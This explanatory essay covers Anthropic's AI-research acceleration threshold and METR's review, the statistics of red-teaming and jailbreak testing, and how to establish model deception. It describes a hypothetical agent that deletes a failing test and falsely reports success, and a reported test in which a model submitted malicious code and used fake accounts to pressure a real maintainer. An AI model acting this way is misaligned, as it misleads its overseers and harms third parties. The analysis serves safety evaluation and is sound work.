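Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two alternative conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires the following:

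- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, further acceleration seems likely.

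Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so the rate has doubled if the improvement reaches 81-fold in a single year.

This takes much more than making researchers twice as productive. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a simple model in which researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally. In that model, making algorithmic progress two to three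 times as fast requires speeding up researchers by the square of that, or about four to nine times.

Anthropic reworded this definition in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Under that reading, the company would have crossed the threshold much sooner.

### How Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold

In May 2026, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the wording of its questions.

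The August risk report put the acceleration suggested by leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. It adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

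The public statement was therefore correct in the narrow sense that 1.97 is less than 2. METR thought the statement understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

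METR ran a longer investigation between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, holding around fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR relies on donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

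Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

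As in the radio trial, the interval includes the threshold. It also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The choice of models also mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who looked only at released products could have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change.

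METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even an exact figure would not directly measure the company's progress.

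Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions force outsiders to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

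Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner traces how its filings for investors changed. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

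In a safety document published a day earlier, Anthropic had said it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

### What Anthropic measured, estimated and chose

The determination combined the following parts:

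| Part of the determination | Kind |
|---|---|
| Models' scores on each benchmark, and the dates when staff could first use them | Measured |
| How much faster the combined score is rising | Estimated, with assumptions about models and tasks |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI | Estimated, largely by expert judgment |
| How fast progress would have been without AI | Estimated |
| How capable future models will be | Forecast |
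| A factor of two, rather than 1.5 or five | Chosen |
| The period to compare with | Chosen |
| Letting an expectation count as well as an observation | Chosen |

The result can depend on the comparison period. Suppose a company's score had risen by an average of 10 points a year, and by 12 points a year in its fastest extended period, before rising by 19 points in the past year. The past year's progress is then 1.9 times the average rate but about 1.6 times the fastest rate. METR compared recent progress with one period, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with both the expected rate and the fastest rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

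The same is true of AI's share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one. A threshold that required AI alone to double the rate would be further away. Anthropic's wording is less strict. It requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so the cause of the acceleration needs less proof than its size.

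Informed people can therefore read the same evidence differently. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic based its finding on expectations. Fuller evidence might settle whether the rate had doubled by November, but not whether a doubling was the right point to act.

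Anthropic had good reason to let expectations count. Benchmarks can show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for clear proof may find its models have already improved a great deal. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A standard could require a company to publish those details with a probability attached. Outsiders would still have to trust the forecast at first, but they could later compare it with what happened.

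Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for measures such as ambitious security research and recording all critical AI development work so that AI can check the records for problems. It also requires an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on models this capable. At the end of November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. Amodei and Häggström could agree that Anthropic has crossed its threshold and still disagree about how long it should wait.

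### Should companies fix thresholds in advance?

Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 51%.

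All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Phrases such as "may consider" let companies decide later whether to take major steps, such as pausing development. Combining the best practices would have produced a score of only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still need to be developed.

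The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading involved some subjective judgment. They also graded against an ideal framework that one of them had helped develop, so people who prefer a different ideal might score the companies differently. Anthropic has substantially rewritten its policy since then. But even if the exact percentages are wrong, it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to act when risks become "severe". California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

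The main argument for fixing precise thresholds in advance is that companies face the most pressure to relax a threshold when they are about to cross it. By then, a company has paid for the model and its competitors may be close behind. People who set the threshold a year earlier did not know which product it would stop. A precise threshold also makes later weakening visible. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a change reflected new knowledge or convenience.

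The case for revising thresholds is that the people who write them know too little. If Anthropic had tied its threshold to its task-based research tests, it would have learned little from them by August 2026. Compute thresholds become less relevant as algorithms improve. Even careful wording can turn out to be ambiguous, as the definition of doubled progress did. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since the first version in September 2023, including five times in 2026. Not all of these changes made the policy vaguer, since Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that some simple threshold definitions became more detailed.

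A company might also revise its policy because it no longer wants to act alone. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

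*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, acknowledges that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. One commenter replied that Anthropic's employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, which is very different from making it depend on what other companies do. This distinction is useful even for someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning, because replacing a test that no longer works is a technical correction, while deciding to accept more risk because competitors do is a value judgment.

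A standard could let a company replace an outdated test at any time but require it to set the threshold for each model before testing that model, so that any later change to the threshold would apply only to later models. Anthropic already publishes the changes between versions of its policy, but these show only how the wording changed, not whether the change would matter in practice. A company could also apply both the old and new thresholds to its latest model and publish the results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, outsiders would know that the revision had made a difference.

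Precise and flexible thresholds can also work together. Anthropic mentions in its policy that it might add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. For example, an estimated 1.5-fold acceleration could automatically trigger an outside review, while the company's leaders would still judge whether progress had doubled. Had this rule been in place in August, the estimate of 1.97 would have triggered the review without anyone first having to decide whether it was close enough to two.

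## When has an AI system been red-teamed enough?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block harmful answers. Red-teamers then try to get past these safeguards so that the developer can fix any weaknesses they find. If they find none, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the experience or time to find any. Red-teaming also has no natural end, unlike a benchmark, which is finished once the model has answered every question.

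*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as often a kind of "existence proof". One harmful answer that testers can reproduce shows that the system can give such answers, but no number of harmless answers shows that it can't.

Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten test requests about politics from an earlier study, which had treated answering any of them as a violation of OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. One team could therefore report ten failures while another, looking at the same ten answers, reports only one.

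### What random testing can show

Suppose a developer checks a chatbot's answers to 3,000 queries drawn at random from ordinary use and finds nothing harmful. The 3/n formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if people send the chatbot 100 million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would have to check 300 million answers without finding a failure.

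Real tests often show less than the formula suggests, because the queries are not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test writers produce many prompts from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of size m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

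n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much evidence as 880 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation within families weakens the evidence from a test that finds no failures.

As with secure computers, the formula doesn't cover deliberate attackers, because they don't choose queries at random. If one in a billion ordinary queries gets past the safeguards, a random test of 3,000 would almost certainly miss the failure. But an attacker who learns from each refusal might find a query that works in a few hours, then reuse it and get past the safeguards nearly every time.

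Testing with prompts that imitate attacks helps only if they resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some of this gap is expected, since attacks differ from ordinary use. Kaur could not check how closely the prompts resembled real attacks, because there appears to be no large public collection of real attacks.

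### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet happened. A model's answers vary, so a query it usually refuses might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. They measured this probability for each query in a small test, then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added queries.

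The growth followed a regular pattern. If the riskiest query's probability is 10 to the power of −k, then k shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, k shrinks by a quarter each time.

| Number of queries | k | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
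| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

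They also found that total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The forecasting method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model, so it suits accidental failures and unsophisticated misuse better than a determined attack. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect it to work at larger scales, but a popular chatbot handles billions of queries, and checking a forecast at that scale would cost too much.

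### How much does a failed attack show?

For skilled attackers, Kaur proposes counting campaigns instead of queries. An expert who sends a hundred queries, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. Counting those queries separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires different testers who don't know what the first team tried.

The value of a failed red-teaming campaign as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. It then fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. The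 table compares this campaign with two others.

| Kind of campaign | Chance of success against an unsafe system | Chance of success against an acceptable system | Probability that the system is unsafe after one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and well aimed | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Finds fault with almost everything | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 48% |

The second campaign shows why a high success rate is not enough. If testers can find a minor failure in almost any system, finding none in a particular system is only modest evidence that it is safe.

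To measure the first probability, a developer could have testers attack a system with a known weakness and record how often they find it. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes this figure. The second is harder to measure because the testers would need a system that people already agree is safe enough.

Published success rates are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the rules of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 chances to get each harmful answer, while the second had one. Automatic graders can also distort a comparison. In their hypothetical example, two systems both fail half the time, but a grader that is 80% accurate on each gives them failure rates of 60% and 46%.

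### When can testers stop?

Kaur derives a stopping rule from how bad each of two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, testers should continue until the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Those odds are equivalent to a probability of 1/101, which is the cut-off C/(C + L) with C = 1 and L = 100.

Each time the skilled campaign above fails, the odds that the system is unsafe are divided by nine. Starting from even odds, two failed campaigns lower them to 1 to 81 and three to 1 to 729, so the testers need three. If a mistaken release is only twenty times as bad as a delay, two are enough. But testers who start 90% sure that the system is unsafe need one more failed campaign in either case, so two teams applying the same rule could stop at different points.

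A fixed budget, such as 200 hours, is much easier to check, but testers might reach it while still finding new problems every day. A standard could instead require testing to continue until new kinds of failure become rare. Testers can check this with a simple method ecologists use to estimate what share of animals belong to species they haven't seen yet. If testers have recorded 50 failures, and five of these are each the only example of their kind, there is about a 5/50 = 10% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. This estimate applies only if they keep searching in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker with a different approach.

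Testers can also let early results determine how much further to search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, testers spend one or two weeks on manual work, and if those results are also worrying, they spend several weeks on deeper testing. This saves experts' time, but if a quick test misses a problem, testers don't run the search that might have found it. The Institute called it an open question how well the quicker tests predict the results of the deeper ones.

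### Expert hours as a measure of safety

If testers get past the safeguards every time, they can still record how long it took. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does this for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The Institute had found one in every system it tested. In two tests concerning biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

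Standards bodies already use a measure like this for safes. Under an American standard, a safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by experts with power tools. But a burglar has to spend those 30 minutes on each safe, whereas a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take seconds to reuse on any copy of the model until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute attack was quick because it used a weakness that was already public.

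Luck may also explain part of the difference. Suppose testers are equally likely to succeed in each minute of searching, and each figure comes from a single search. The 95% interval for the true ratio of average search times would then run from about 1 to about 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but the figure of 40 is very rough. More searches by separate teams would make it more precise, though the Institute noted in *Early lessons* that it usually tested each red-teaming scenario only once.

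The choice of system and subject matters too. The British government presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is true of these two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's red team, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were slightly weaker than those that lasted seven hours, because the requests were about different subjects.

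A figure for expert hours can also become outdated without any change to the system. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool may need little expert time, so a figure from before the tool existed could make the system seem much safer than it is.

Finally, someone who gets an answer from a model may not be able to do harm with it. The Institute cautions that its tests don't measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Even with perfect measurements, a regulator would have to decide which attackers to plan for, because seven hours of work might discourage a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

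### What banks' rules specify

Banks have a more developed system for testing their defences. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which accredited firms attack a bank's computer systems with the bank's permission. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires many of the most important financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years.

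In the European tests, an outside firm first studies who is likely to attack that bank and how. Testers then spend at least 12 weeks attacking the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the test. If the testers get stuck, those staff can help them past an obstacle so they can try the next one. Afterwards, the bank has to plan how to fix what the testers found. The law also sets requirements for the testers' expertise, reputation and insurance.

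The authorities then attest that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. Financial regulators have standardized how testers search for weaknesses, without claiming to know what it proves when they find none.

Much of this would carry over to AI. A standard could cover the following:

| Subject | What a standard could require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Relevant expertise and independence from the developer | Whether they are as inventive as real attackers |
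| Access | The version due for release, and versions with some safeguards turned off | Whether attackers could get deeper access, for example by stealing the model |
| Effort | A minimum number of hours and of separate teams | Whether more time would have uncovered something |
| Coverage | A list of harms, languages and types of user | Whether the list is complete |
| Severity | A scale with an example at each level | How to compare different kinds of harm |
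| Reporting | Hours, campaigns and failures, with the unit of counting | Whether the result is good enough |
| Retesting | New tests at fixed intervals and after certain changes | Whether a change not on the list matters |

Even the reporting requirement would improve on current practice. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. An older document, on Anthropic's Claude 2, reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses got that rating, so readers couldn't calculate how often a user would receive such a response.

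Independence and access are harder to secure for AI than for banks, which cannot refuse a test that a financial regulator orders. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company that can refuse a test, or end the arrangement afterwards, has some influence over how demanding the test is.

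### Standards for AI red-teaming

International standards for red-teaming are still at an early stage. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification, TS 42119-7, that would define terms and give guidance on planning tests, carrying them out and reporting the results. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as an approved work item on its page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, so members have agreed to write the document but have not finished it. The planned scope does not mention a minimum number of hours or an acceptable failure rate.

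A related project, TS 42119-8, covers how to assess systems that answer written prompts, including by red-teaming. According to ISO/IEC, a working group has prepared a draft. In November 2025, ISO/IEC published a general specification for testing AI systems, which helps testers choose methods based on a system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025).

ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, has gone further on security. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* reports that ETSI's EN 304 223 requires security testing before an AI system's release and encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from a broad reading of the standard. Government guidance from 2026 is less helpful because the international network's guide for evaluators doesn't cover red-teaming.

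### Missing threats and changing systems

Testers can't prove that their list of threats is complete, just as Weinberg's reactor engineers couldn't prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current work focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A team that spends months questioning a chatbot may never test what happens when a company gives the chatbot access to its email. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team tries to avoid this by imitating real attacks on complete products. A standard could require developers to test the model for technical flaws, imitate real attacks on the complete product, and ask outsiders what is missing from the list of threats. These steps would make a serious omission less likely, though no one could say by how much.

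Results also become less reliable as the system changes. *Early lessons* suggests retesting after the developer updates the model, lets it search the web or accept longer inputs, or lets customers train it further. A standard could list these changes as triggers for retesting. But almost any update could in theory open a new weakness, and repeating weeks of expert work after each one would be impractical, so somebody has to judge which earlier results still apply.

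Changes outside the company are harder to list. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network. A red team that planned for attackers working alone may have underestimated people who can now use such models, although breaking into a network is different from getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Banks deal with this by commissioning a new study of likely attackers before each test, but their three-year interval between tests is very long for AI.

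### Is red-teaming just for show?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found no agreement on what the testers should look for, how long they should look or what they should publish. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones unexplored.

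"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" accepts that red-teaming can be useful, but objects to treating the fact that a company has done some as evidence of safety. It proposes a list of questions for organisers to answer, including which version of the system they are testing, who is on the team and how much risk they will accept. A company could answer all of them and still run a poor test, but outsiders would be much more likely to notice.

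Much has improved since then. The AI Security Institute's searches have helped companies find and fix weaknesses, so they are not purely theatrical. But Kaur's review suggests that the criticism of reporting still holds.

If a stricter standard listed the exact attacks that a system must withstand, developers could train their models to refuse those attacks and little else. Those models would pass but could still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't on the list. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose its next test. The system found more failures than a fixed set of attacks did on every model where the researchers could compare the two. But the researchers caution that their results don't estimate how often a system fails in real use. A fixed set of attacks also makes it easier to compare systems.

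This is a good argument against publishing a fixed list of attacks, but not against having criteria. The rules for banks specify the testers, the minimum duration and the reporting, while the attacks change with each test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly measures whether testers can reproduce a failure and how much it differs from known failures.

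A standard could also require testers to report success rates for known and new attacks separately. If known attacks worked 2% of the time and new ones 30%, the developer probably trained the model for the test. If both figures were 2%, this would be less likely, though the testers would still need to show that their new attacks were really different from the old ones.

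## Can a fixed procedure establish that a model was deceptive?

It is harder to show that a model was deceptive than to show that it gave a dangerous answer. A red-teamer can show the dangerous answer to anyone who doubts the finding, but deception depends on why the model wrote something as well as what it wrote. People also define deception differently, so a standard would first have to choose a definition.

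### Four definitions applied to one transcript

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair a billing program and report back when the program passes its tests. The agent fixes most of the faults, but one of the 40 tests still fails. It deletes that test, runs the other 39, and reports that every test in the suite now passes. The user concludes that the program works and sends out the month's bills.

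If deception means making a false statement, the agent did not deceive anyone, because the suite contained only 39 tests by the time it reported, and all of them passed. Reviewers can apply this definition with little more than the report and the facts, but it excludes true statements that mislead and includes innocent mistakes.

If deception means causing a false belief, the agent deceived the user. But the verdict would be the same if the agent had deleted the test after mistaking it for a duplicate. And if the user had noticed that a test was missing, the same report would not have been deceptive, because it would not have caused a false belief.

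A stricter definition requires that the system caused the false belief because the belief served its goal, here getting the work accepted. One transcript can't show this, but reviewers can rerun the task after telling the agent that the user will accept an incomplete repair. If the agent gives a misleading report in 60 of 100 runs under the original instructions and in only 5 of 100 under the new ones, its reports probably depend on whether misleading the user helps. If it gives 60 misleading reports under both sets of instructions, it may just be bad at writing reports.

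The most demanding definition requires intent to mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write that a deceiver must mislead someone while "privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user was unlikely to count the tests, that would be strong evidence of intent. If it wrote instead that the test was out of date, reviewers would have to decide whether that was its reason or an excuse.

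| Definition | Did the agent deceive the user? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | No | The report and the list of tests |
| A false belief caused in someone | Yes | What the user concluded, and whether the report led to it |
| A false belief caused because it serves the system's goal | Yes, if misleading reports become rarer when they no longer help | Reruns under changed conditions |
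| Intent to mislead | Yes, if the agent had registered the fault and aimed to hide it | Written reasoning, answers to questions and perhaps the model's internal activity |

A committee could adopt any of these definitions. But if it counted every false statement as deceptive, a model that makes many honest mistakes would look worse than one that misleads people rarely but skilfully. Intent matters to developers partly because it helps them predict what a model will do next. Better information should correct a mistaken model, but a model that aims to mislead may find another way to do it. The definition based on goals is a reasonable compromise because experiments can test it, although someone still has to say what the model's goal is.

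### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that researchers studying scheming often report intent when their evidence supports a much weaker claim. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Enthusiasts thought she had invented a phrase, but she could also have been naming the water and then the bird.

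The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to use sentences. When he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign string was just a repeated request for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

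Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked adequate control conditions. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, as any model that follows instructions would. In other studies, models told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down sometimes kept working. They suggest testing the same conflict on a harmless subject, by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the conflicting instructions could explain the shutdown results without any desire to survive.

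Finally, they object to language that assumes intentions. In one study, a model wrote favourable comments about a company at the company's request, then did not mention that request when asked to report unethical ones. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical.

*Lessons from a Chimp* also answers several likely objections. One is that anecdotes are enough when researchers worry about the worst case. As in red-teaming, one reproducible example is enough to show that a model can mislead its users, but researchers need counts and controls to find out how often it does so and why. Another objection is that AI models improve quickly and chimpanzees do not. Summerfield and colleagues accept this and agree that some preliminary findings are worth publishing.

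They are less sympathetic to the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They think this argument encourages groupthink. Both sides are partly right, and Douglas's view of values in science can reconcile them. A regulator can act on a 5% chance of scheming because a mistake would be terrible, without pretending that the chance is 50%.

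### The July 2026 test

A year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, AISI investigated a much more serious case. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, asking several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately allowed the models to use the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

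In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

AISI's first descriptions were cautious. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quotes the phrase "novel and potentially deceptive". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

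Anthropic's phrase fits the fake accounts well. Mythos 5 presented them as separate people, which served its task. They are hard to explain except as an attempt to make the maintainer think several people supported the change. That explanation works whether or not Mythos 5 had concluded that the maintainer was real.

The model's repeated statements that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise are harder to interpret. They were false, but they could have been honest mistakes, lies, or conclusions the model reached because they allowed it to continue.

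### Replaying the run

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers removed wording from the summary that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another program with no internet access simulated the rest of the run.

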